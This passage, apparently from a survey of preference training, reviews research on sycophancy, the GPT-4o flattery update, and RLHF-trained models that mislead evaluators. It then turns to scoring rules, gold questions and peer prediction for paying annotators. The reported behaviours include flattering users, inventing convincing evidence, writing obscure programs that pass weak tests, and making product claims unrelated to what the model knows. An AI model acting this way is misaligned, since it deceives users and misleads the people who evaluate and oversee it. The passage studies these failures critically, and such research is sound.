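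Studies disagree about whether preference training creates sycophancy or only strengthens it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families. Some were base models, which had only been pretrained. Others had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and some of those had then gone through preference training.

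The researchers put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" in front of a multiple-choice question and read off the probability of each letter. They defined two quantities:

gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. A push of 1.5 overturns a gap of 1 but not a gap of 2. A model that switches less often after training may therefore be pushed just as much by suggestions as before, but start with a larger gap in favor of its first answer.

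Base models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly preserved this order. When the user instead objected after the model answered ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."), the three base models that could be tested this way mostly kept their correct answers, but every later version gave them up more often than its base model did. If the user named an alternative after the model answered, the later versions changed their answers to 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12% to 52% of their answers.

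Preference labels can't be the only cause, because the models already gave in this way after supervised fine-tuning. Tülu 3 gave in most at that stage and less after DPO. OLMo 2, another open model family, gave in more with each stage of training.

Yao and colleagues think that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured different behaviours. Those that found sycophancy in base models mostly put the user's opinion in the prompt, while others challenged finished assistants on their answers. Some conflict remains between the findings that Yao and colleagues cite. Genadi and colleagues found that small base models gave up their answers about half the time when challenged, while Blank and colleagues found that giving in increased mainly during preference training. Yao and colleagues' own results come from multiple-choice questions and mostly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters,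 which answered without reasoning first.

#### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

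According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial liked it. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

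A thumbs-up combines accuracy, tone and flattery in one bit, so the episode looks like a case of harm from pooled labels, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and gave no results for the same update without the thumbs data. The raters were also judging responses to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues suspect produces more sycophancy. Paid annotators who judge other people's conversations might not have the same effect.

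### Persuasion without accuracy

Training can also make a model better at defending wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained to imitate people's judgments of such arguments and the other trained on votes from Arena. The reward for programs used no human labels. A program earned it by passing the problem's two simplest tests, because people checking programs tend to try only a few simple cases.

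The researchers then paid people to judge whether the models' outputs were correct. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story question, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
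| Stories, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on programs written after training. The trained models invented more convincing evidence about the stories. Their programs were harder to read, and some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

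Because all these questions had right answers and the evaluators judged only correctness, the results are mostly about weak judges. The programming result, which doesn't involve preference labels, shows that a poor automatic check can have the same effect as a poor annotator.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the story results. They examined the code and found that the reward models never received the stories, and that the model in training received only a short opening section. A check with GPT-4o found that about 86% to 88% of these extracts lacked the information needed to answer. Neither model usually had enough information to identify the right answer, so training could reward little except a plausible argument.

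Chandna and colleagues reran the Arena version with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the full text accounted for most of the improvement. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or the version with judgments of arguments, so it is unknown whether the corrected model would still mislead people when it was wrong. They also found that roughly a third of the programming problems had been cut off, but they didn't rerun that experiment.

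In a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues reply that many companies also have to shorten texts, and that real annotators don't have time to check a long article for every answer. This is a fair reason to study poorly informed judges, but a weaker defence of shortening the text the model sees, because a model can't learn to give an answer it can't find. The story experiment is best read as evidence about training in which the facts are unavailable, and it provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

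#### Claims that stop following what the model knows

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a model that did have the relevant facts. They borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech indifferent to the truth. In their simulated shop, an assistant sees some or all of each product's features, while the customer sees only the price. They varied what the assistant knew about the one feature the customer wanted, and compared Llama-3-8b with a version trained by RLHF to satisfy customers immediately.

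| What the assistant knew | Claimed that the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the model had become confused, Liang and colleagues estimated its belief from the probability it gave to each option in a multiple-choice question. Their Bullshit Index is

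1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it says so. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. A consistent liar would also score 0, because its claims would depend on its beliefs in reverse. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The researchers conclude that the model still had a fair idea of the truth but had become less committed to reporting it.

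Customers gave the trained assistant top marks more often, but some of its tactics harmed them more than before training. Paltering (making true statements that mislead) lowered a measure of how well customers' purchases served them by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 after. Four kinds of misleading language, including paltering, rose by 27 to 58 percentage points in the shop but by only 8 to 10 points across a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. These figures are rough because a language model did the counting, and people shown such examples agreed only slightly better than chance about which were misleading. The table of product claims is more reliable because the researchers controlled the facts.

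A satisfaction rating combines the pleasure of hearing good news with a guess about whether the news is true. The shop experiment is therefore one of the better demonstrations of harm from combining the two in one signal. But customers gave their ratings without being able to check the feature, so the experiment can't show whether the harm came from the combined signal or from their lack of information. Ratings given after customers have seen the product would better separate these two causes.

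### Overconfidence

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Yao and colleagues cite earlier research in which base models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and post-training made them less so. Their own measurements fit this pattern. Post-training increased the model's preference for its first choice over its second, measured in log-odds, by a factor of about two to twenty. On a broad test of knowledge, the released models typically gave their first choice a probability between 89% and 100%, well above their accuracy. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets.

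The researchers point out that they measured how firmly models held their answers, not calibration. A calibration test would group answers by probability and check how many in each group were right. Preference labels alone also didn't produce this firmness. In OLMo 2 it increased at every stage, starting with supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3 it increased through fine-tuning and DPO, then stayed the same in the last stage, which used verifiable rewards. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 showed a similar increase. These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, and those of late 2026 may differ.

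Annotators' preference for assertive text could well contribute to overconfidence. But training can produce it even with perfectly accurate labels. Suppose a calibrated model gives 70% to one answer and 30% to another, and on questions like this its first choice is right 70% of the time. If it answers in those proportions, it is right this often:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

Suppose a model would be right 70% of the time if it always gave its first choice. Rewarding correct answers pushes the probability of that choice towards 100%, even though the choice is no more likely to be correct than before. The KL penalty slows this but doesn't reverse it. This overconfidence arises because training rewards the answer without also rewarding an accurate probability, so separating facts from taste wouldn't fix it. Annotators' taste for assertive wording may matter more for the confidence a model expresses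 in words.

### How style affects facts, and facts affect politics

Pooling style and accuracy would matter less if the two were independent inside a model, because developers could correct one without affecting the other. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether they are independent in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, rewrote the models' replies to be warmer while keeping the content, and fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the results.

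The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, but it was 11.9 when the user expressed sadness and 11 when the user stated a false belief.

The study tested several other explanations for the warm models' extra errors. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop for the smallest model on one test, so they hadn't become less capable in general. Their answers were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. The most useful control was fine-tuning two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points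 lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the extra errors. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar effect to warm fine-tuning, but it was smaller and less consistent.

No annotators chose between answers in this experiment, so their mistakes cannot have caused the result. Over-optimisation against a reward model is also ruled out. Pretraining is a likely source of the link between warmth and inaccuracy, since people who write warmly often avoid contradicting each other, and a model could have learned the two habits together. The main remaining doubt is whether the warm rewrites kept the content. If they softened some corrections, the models would have learned to do the same. Either way, the result suggests that labels favouring a friendly tone could reduce accuracy even if no annotator preferred a false statement.

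Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, looked for an effect in the other direction. They trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, then tested them on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements on the same topics. The training data came from four sources: scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts written by language models.

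The researchers trained models of three sizes on each source, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data also leaned left, but they differed in size, data and training method, so comparing them doesn't reveal the cause.

Fulay and colleagues tried to rule out two explanations for the lean. One was political content in the data, which made up about 2% of the misconceptions data and less than 1% of the rest, so they removed it before training. The other was that false statements and right-leaning ones happened to share certain phrases. If so, a simple model trained only on runs of three words should show the same lean. It did for the facts written by language models, but not for the other three sources.

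Pretraining is a plausible remaining explanation. The base models may have read text in which scientific facts and left-leaning views appear together, and training on truth could have strengthened the association. Training the same models on the same statements with shuffled labels would help to test this. The models also leaned left on climate, energy and labour unions but right on taxation and the death penalty. Some of the political statements contain factual claims. If a left-leaning statement about climate change is also more accurate, a reward model for truth should score it higher, and the score would reflect a factual judgment as well as a political one.

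### Training on verifiable rewards alone

The political lean that Fulay and colleagues found shows that even purely factual labels can affect how a model treats open questions. Developers who replaced all their preference labels with verifiable rewards could therefore still change a model's values without meaning to. The model could also lose some of the style it had learned from preference labels, as DeepSeek found when an early version of R1 mixed languages in its answers.

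Wen and colleagues ran a small test of this by repeating their training with a reward for true correctness, which meant choosing the right answer about the story or passing every test for the program. This is one of the few comparisons that changes only the reward. Correctness went up, and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less than after training on the imperfect rewards. The evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated when they judged programs.

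However, the explanations for the story answers suffered. Because the reward depended only on the final choice, nothing in training improved the arguments, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. The answers became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. This hurts readers who have to decide whether to trust an answer. The test covered only 160 questions, and the story model still saw shortened texts. Its accuracy may have improved partly because the wording of the options gave clues.

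Wen and colleagues didn't measure variety. In theory, a reward for correctness should do little harm to variety among correct answers. If a model gives one valid proof 60% of the time and another 20%, both receive the same reward, so the best solution to the RLHF objective keeps the ratio at three to one. A preference reward that favours the first proof's style would raise that ratio. Real training only approximates the best solution, and it may settle on whichever correct answer it finds first.

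## Scoring checkable judgments against outcomes

An annotator who prefers the friendly answer with the 6-gram limit usually earns as much as one who checks the limit in the leaflet. When a claim's truth can be established, a developer can change this by asking annotators how likely the claim is to be true and paying them more the closer their estimates are to the outcome.

### Proper scoring rules

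A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability and an outcome into a reward or a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect to do worse with any other report. According to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), Brier first suggested scoring rules in 1950 as a way to evaluate weather forecasts.

Let r be the reported probability that answer A is correct, and let y be 1 if it turns out to be correct and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier rule charges a loss of

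(r − y)²

Suppose an annotator believes with probability 0.7 that A is correct. Reporting 0.7 costs 0.09 if A is correct and 0.49 if it isn't, so the expected loss is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Someone who believes A is 70% likely to be correct but reports certainty has an expected loss of 0.30, since the loss is 0 if A is correct and 1 if it isn't. In general, someone who believes the probability is q and reports r has an expected loss of q(1 − q) + (r − q)². An honest report makes the second term zero, but only learning more about the question can reduce the first.

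The logarithmic rule charges −log of the probability that the annotator gave to what actually happened. It also favours the honest report, but it punishes overconfidence more severely. These are the expected losses for the annotator who believes 0.7:

| Reported probability | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
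| 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

Nobody can collect an infinite penalty from an annotator, so the Brier rule is easier to write into a contract.

Many other proper rules exist. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, cite a 1971 result by Savage that describes all of them. For a proper rule, the payment that an honest forecaster expects is a convex curve when plotted against the forecaster's belief. The expected payment from any fixed report is a straight line that touches this curve. A convex curve never falls below such a line, so no report has a higher expected payment than the honest one.

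If annotators are instead paid 10 cents for choosing the correct answer, they choose A whether they think it has a 51%, 70% or 99% chance of being correct. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) explains that a choice gets its meaning from the payment rule, which determines the range of beliefs for which that choice is best. Here, choosing A means only that the annotator thinks A is more than 50% likely to be correct. Suppose two annotators who are guessing put that chance at 55%, and a third, who has looked up the answer, puts it at 5%. The majority picks A, although the average probability is only 38%.

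A badly chosen payment rule can reward annotators for misreporting their probabilities. Suppose the developer pays 10 cents minus 10 cents times the distance between the reported probability r and the outcome y, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An annotator who believes the probability is 0.7 then expects 5.8 cents for reporting 0.7 and 7 cents for reporting 1.

### Turning an answer into a claim

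To use a scoring rule, a developer needs a claim taken from the answer, a procedure that will settle it, a date and a payment. The payment could be 10 cents × [1 − (r − y)²] for each claim. The other three might look like this:

| Claim taken from the answer | What settles it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy adult can safely take 6 grams of paracetamol a day | The leaflet | The same day |
| This function gives the right total for every invoice | Hidden tests | Within seconds |
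| The central bank will cut rates at its next meeting | The bank's announcement | Next month |
| These steps will fix the user's printer | The user's report | After the user has tried them |

The developer has to settle the wording of each question before anyone knows the outcome. "When did Malaysia become independent?" needs a note on whether it refers to the Federation of Malaya, or two annotators with the same knowledge could receive different scores. A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and annotators will concentrate on the kinds the developer scores.

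The developer needs annotators' forecasts only when resolving every claim would be too slow or too expensive. It can then resolve a random 5% of claims and pay annotators 20 times as much for each forecast on those claims. Their expected earnings and their incentive to be honest stay the same, provided that they can't guess which claims the developer will check.

### Spot checks and gold questions

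Some outcomes arrive too late to be much use in deciding annotators' bonuses. The outcome of advice about retirement savings, for example, may not be known for 30 years. Developers can instead test annotators on questions that they can settle now, and assume that annotators who are careful with those are also careful with the rest. Developers can run spot checks, in which an expert reviews a sample of an annotator's finished work, or mix gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, in with ordinary tasks.

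Spot checks against an expert's answers catch careless annotators much more easily on questions of fact than on questions of taste. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who reads some comparisons carefully and clicks at random on the others. A careful reader's choice is like a random draw from the population's preferences. Suppose an expert's choice is too. If people split 60/40 over two poems, a careful annotator agrees with the expert 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while someone clicking at random agrees 50% of the time. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 2,500 checks. If careful annotators and the expert each get a factual question right 95% of the time, they agree about 90% of the time, and around six checks are enough.

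For preferences, Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether each annotator's judgments are consistent with one another. This avoids penalizing unusual taste but, like other consistency checks, can't catch a mistake the annotator makes consistently.

#### A contract with a bonus

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied how well gold questions can motivate annotators. In their model, a company offers base pay plus a bonus. The annotator sees the offer and decides how carefully to work, which the company can't observe. The company estimates this care from the answers to n gold questions and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough. Annotators dislike both effort and risk, so the company has to compensate them for the chance that they work carefully and still fail the test.

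The researchers compared this with an ideal contract under which the company could observe care directly. The company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to

1 / √(n log n)

Going from 100 gold questions to 1,000 reduces the loss only about fourfold, because annotators respond to the test. When more questions make a pass almost certain at their current level of care, they can save effort by taking less care, until passing is in doubt again. If their care were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially with the number of questions.

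Paying in proportion to the measured quality may work better than an all-or-nothing bonus. In the related model that Liu, Wang and colleagues analysed, the loss under proportional pay shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of questions. They proved that no other kind of contract makes it shrink faster.

Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for choosing gold questions. The answer should be highly certain, because when careful people disagree on a question, a wrong answer is weak evidence of low effort. The question should also look like the ordinary ones, so that annotators treat them the same way. To find such questions, the researchers pick the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts then filter them. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label for over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

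For checkable judgments, this method has a serious weakness. A reward model trained on mixed labels can confidently rate the assertive answer with the wrong dose as better. If that pair became a gold question, an annotator who checked the leaflet and chose the correct answer would lose the bonus. Developers could avoid this by taking gold answers from sources or by planting errors, such as changing "4 grams" to "6 grams" in an otherwise good answer. Planted errors would also test whether annotators catch the mistakes they tend to miss, whereas the pairs a reward model is most confident about are likely to be easy.

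The researchers tested their criteria on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each person chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, including two gold questions. For half of the participants, the gold questions were ordinary pairs chosen by the reward model, while the other half saw the same pairs with an instruction such as "please select Response 2 to get the bonus". Everyone knew that a bonus worth half of the base pay depended on an attention check.

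Among people given ordinary-looking gold questions, those who got both right agreed with the reference answers on 92.2% of the other seven comparisons, and those who missed at least one agreed on 81.1%. Among people given instructed questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was 11 points with the ordinary-looking questions and 7 with the instructed ones, but that 4-point difference could easily be chance, since each half had only 45 people and seven comparisons per person. The experiment is evidence that gold questions can identify good annotators, but not that they make anyone work harder, because it had no group without a bonus.

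### When only one answer has an outcome

Anyone can check the paracetamol limit in both answers against the leaflet, whichever one the user reads. But when a user follows one answer's practical advice, such as how to fix a printer, nobody learns whether the other answer's advice would have worked. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) note in *Decision-Relevant Predictions* that nobody can check the accuracy of forecasts about actions that weren't taken.

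This can also give forecasters a reason to lie. Researchers have studied the problem in decision markets, where people forecast the results of several options before someone chooses one. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two programmers, A or B, is more likely to finish a project on time. The market currently gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance, and pays forecasters for improving its estimates. One forecaster thinks the right figures are 70% for A and 80% for B.

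If this forecaster is honest, the manager hires B, and the forecaster earns nothing because they had nothing to add about B. But if the forecaster lowers B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse programmer, and the forecaster collects the reward for correcting A's figure.

The manager can remove this incentive by choosing partly at random. Suppose the favourite gets the job 95% of the time and the other programmer 5% of the time. The manager scores the forecast about whoever is hired and divides that score by the person's chance of getting the job, so if the other programmer is hired, the score is multiplied by 20. The forecaster's expected reward is then the sum of the expected scores for both forecasts, whoever the favourite is.

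Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can be strictly proper only if every option has some chance of being chosen. As that chance approaches zero, the most the manager might have to pay grows without limit. An AI developer using such a market would therefore have to show a few users the less promising answer, which it could reasonably do for printer instructions but not for advice about chest pain.

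Hudson proposed another solution in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). Two forecasters make predictions about every option, the decision-maker picks the best one, and each forecaster receives their own score for that option minus the other's. If both hold the same beliefs and one is honest, the other can't expect to outscore them on any option, and so gains nothing by steering the choice. But shared beliefs are a demanding condition. If one annotator knows something about answer A that the other doesn't, they can again expect to gain by steering the choice towards A. The method therefore seems better suited to two copies of an AI system than to two people. Even then, as Hudson and colleagues point out, honesty about the options not chosen is neither penalized nor rewarded.

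#### Feedback after the consequences

Developers can also collect ordinary preference labels later, once people have seen what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS*, using a simulated shop much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*. A customer who needs a particular feature, such as an 8K television, asks a chatbot about three products and then buys one or leaves. In ordinary RLHF, the customer judges the chatbot right after that decision. In the hindsight version, a language model simulates the outcome, so a customer who bought something learns whether it has the feature before judging the chatbot.

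The language model Llama-3.1-70B, playing the customer, produced the training labels by comparing conversations in two shops and choosing the better service. The researchers measured customers' true benefit on a scale where buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores up to 1, depending on how its price compares with the lowest price for a suitable product.

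After reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71. With hindsight feedback instead, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the average benefit was higher, at 0.18.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of chatbots based on Llama-3-8B and trained by DPO in each way. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning what they had bought:

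| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People felt about equally satisfied with the two chatbots during the conversation, and a difference appeared only after the purchase. Hindsight feedback still pools facts and pleasantness in a single choice and changes only what the customer knows. The improvement it brought therefore suggests that missing information, rather than pooling, caused much of the harm in the *Machine Bullshit* shop. Pooling might matter more where people knowingly give up accuracy for comfort.

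Liang and colleagues argue that scoring a chatbot's answers in hindsight works even if the simulated outcomes are inaccurate, because the chatbot's sales talk can't influence the simulation. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, customers' average benefit was still positive, at 0.12. But their argument covers only the incentive to mislead. If the simulator wrongly predicted that 6 grams of paracetamol was harmless, scoring in hindsight would reward the chatbot for recommending that dose.

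Feedback based on outcomes can still miss a better option that the user didn't choose. In one failure that the researchers report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 one also had them. The customer bought the $950 model and found that its racks were adjustable, but nothing in the feedback showed that the chatbot had left out a cheaper one.

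### Paying for the effort of checking

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty, but annotators who report that they don't know often earn nearly as much as those who know the answer. Suppose an annotator judging whether a dose is right earns 10 cents × [1 − (r − y)²], where r is the reported probability that it is right and y is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. An annotator who has no idea can report 50% and earn 7.5 cents, or look up the answer, report it with certainty and earn 10 cents. If each search takes two minutes, an hour of searching earns an extra 75 cents.

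The incentive to check is weakest for annotators who are confident but wrong. Someone who is 95% sure that the 6-gram limit is correct expects to gain only half a cent from opening the leaflet. They would actually gain 9 cents, because their wrong answer earns 1 cent if they don't check. Showing annotators their past scores might help them notice such mistakes, and *Forecasting* mentions this as a way for experts to improve.

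All proper scoring rules reward honest reporting, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that they differ in how strongly they reward the effort of gathering information. The best rule depends on what annotators could learn and on the limits to payment. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the quadratic (Brier) and logarithmic rules are each optimal in some settings. Liu and Saona report that when the developer knows what checking could reveal and every payment must lie between fixed limits, the best rule depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the starting probability.

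With a starting probability of 50% and a limit of 10 cents, that rule pays 10 cents for picking the right side and nothing for picking the wrong one. Checking raises expected pay from 5 cents to 10, twice the gain under the Brier rule. But the rule discards the 0.7, because only the pick affects pay. A developer who wants both effort and probabilities could pay half by each rule. Checking would then raise the annotator's expected pay by 3.75 cents, and reporting honest probabilities would still maximize it.

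An answer with many claims is also difficult to score. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that averaging separate scores over several items can be far from the best way to encourage effort.

Risk aversion can also distort reports. In an example from Liu and Saona, an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and reports 75% earns 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% earns a guaranteed 75. A sufficiently cautious analyst takes the guaranteed payment, so the rule isn't proper for that person. Risk aversion matters little when annotators earn pennies on thousands of claims, but more when the developer scores only 5% of claims and pays 20 times as much for each. One solution is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. A score of 0.79 then becomes a 79% chance of the prize, and even a cautious annotator does best by reporting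 honestly.

### Annotators who care how the model turns out

Annotators may also have a stake in what the model learns. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from a park to a banquet hall if rain is likely. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

Suppose a developer trains a model to state any claim that annotators consider more than 50% likely. An annotator thinks a claim about their employer's product is 30% likely to be true but wants the model to state it. Under the 10-cent Brier payment, reporting just over 50% costs them about 10 × 0.2² = 0.4 cents in expected pay, so they will lie if influencing the model is worth more than that to them.

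Boutilier adjusts the payment so that pay and personal benefit together follow a proper rule. If the annotator would value the model's statement at 1 cent, the developer pays 1 cent less whenever the annotator's report leads the model to make that statement. To do this, the developer must know the annotator's stake, which is rarely the case. Larger payments help even without that knowledge. With a maximum payment of k, shifting a report by δ lowers expected pay by kδ², so someone with a stake of b gains nothing by shifting it more than √(b/k). For a stake of a tenth of a cent, that limit is 10 percentage points with a 10-cent payment and about 3 points with a one-dollar payment.

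Getting annotators to report honestly is much harder without outcomes to check their reports against. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who have different tastes and care only about the final model. It proves that, in the worst case, a single strategic annotator can make the model produced by one existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. With k annotators, a method that removes every incentive to lie may achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit, which is also a worst-case result. The researchers found a method that does better under extra assumptions, but it leaves a small incentive to misreport.

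Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use the desire for influence as the reward. Annotators forecast which answer customers will prefer, and after each round the developer multiplies each annotator's weight by

1 − α × (average Brier loss)

where α sets how quickly weights change. For five annotators and 100 rounds, their formula gives an α of about 0.12. If one annotator's average loss is 0.1 and another's is 0.3, the more accurate one ends up with about 12 times as much weight. An annotator who wants as much total weight as possible should therefore report honestly. But someone who cares about one topic could be accurate on everything else, build up weight, and then use it to mislead the developer on that topic. The researchers tested the method only in simulations with randomly generated preferences.

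### What happens when developers score taste

No outcome can show which of two poems about goldfish is better, but a developer could pay annotators for agreeing with the majority. Suppose an annotator prefers poem A but picks B to earn the payment, because they expect most people to prefer B. The label then records their forecast of other people's taste instead of their own preference.

If the developer wants to know what a population prefers, a survey can settle the question. The developer can ask annotators what share of pensioners will find a joke offensive, then use the Brier rule to score each forecast against the survey result. Instead of running a large survey, the developer can score each forecast against the answer of one pensioner chosen at random. Annotators still get the best expected score by reporting their honest estimate of the share, although their pay will depend more on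 luck.

Gold questions about taste also lead annotators to make forecasts, in this case of what the person who wrote the answer key would say. A company may want this if its annotators are meant to stand in for its own staff, as in Coyne's extension model.

Paying annotators for agreement produces misleading data when the developer wants their own views. In Community Alignment, a minority of annotators preferred paragraphs to lists. If they had all known that lists were more popular and had been paid to match the majority, they would have chosen lists too. Their preference would have been missing from the data, and a developer who took agreement as a sign of quality would have thought the data was very good.

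Hao and Duan analysed a system in which annotators have to predict one another, with no outside survey to anchor their answers. The system uses the median report, and each annotator wants theirs to be the one chosen. In equilibrium, all the annotators report the same arbitrary value, which may not match what they think.

A developer who wants both kinds of information can ask annotators which poem they prefer, for a flat fee, and then ask them to forecast what share of readers will agree, for a payment that depends on the results of a survey. The flat fee gives annotators no reason to lie about their own preference, but it also doesn't reward them for reading the poems carefully.

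## Peer prediction when there is no answer to check

Peer prediction is meant to reward annotators for reading the poems carefully, which a flat fee doesn't do, without needing an answer key. It pays each annotator according to how their reports relate to other annotators' reports, using a formula under which honest reports earn the most if everyone else is honest. Economists call this an equilibrium, because nobody can earn more by changing only their own behaviour. The theory mostly assumes that annotators care about their pay and not about what the model learns.

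### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose a developer asks readers whether they like each poem in a series. Half of the poems please 90% of readers and the other half please 60%, and nobody can tell in advance which kind a poem is. A reader who dislikes a poem can infer that there is an 80% chance it is one of the less popular ones. That reader should still expect 66% of other readers to like it (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6). A reader who likes the poem should expect 78%.

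If the developer pays 10 cents for matching a randomly chosen reader, someone who dislikes the poem expects 3.4 cents for saying so and 6.6 cents for claiming to like it. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that paying for agreement makes honesty the best strategy only if people always expect their own answer to be the most common one. Even then, annotators can earn more by agreeing to say "like" every time, which gets them all the full 10 cents without reading the poems.

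### Three ways to reward an unpopular opinion

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Their method treats each report as a forecast of what someone else will report. In the poem example, the developer would translate "like" into a forecast of a 78% chance that another reader likes the poem, and "dislike" into a forecast of 66%. It would then score the forecast against that other reader's report with a proper scoring rule. Under the Brier rule, a reader who dislikes the poem expects a loss of 0.224 if they report honestly and 0.239 if they lie.

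The difference is small, but it now favours telling the truth. The method also requires the developer to know in advance how opinions are distributed, which Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, call extremely unrealistic. People can also still lower their loss by colluding. If everyone says "like", each person's loss is only 0.048, compared with an average of 0.185 when everyone is honest.

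In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec replaced the developer's knowledge with an extra question. Each person gives an answer and also estimates what share of people will give each possible answer. Someone who gives answer k receives the score

log(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ x_m log(p_m / x_m)

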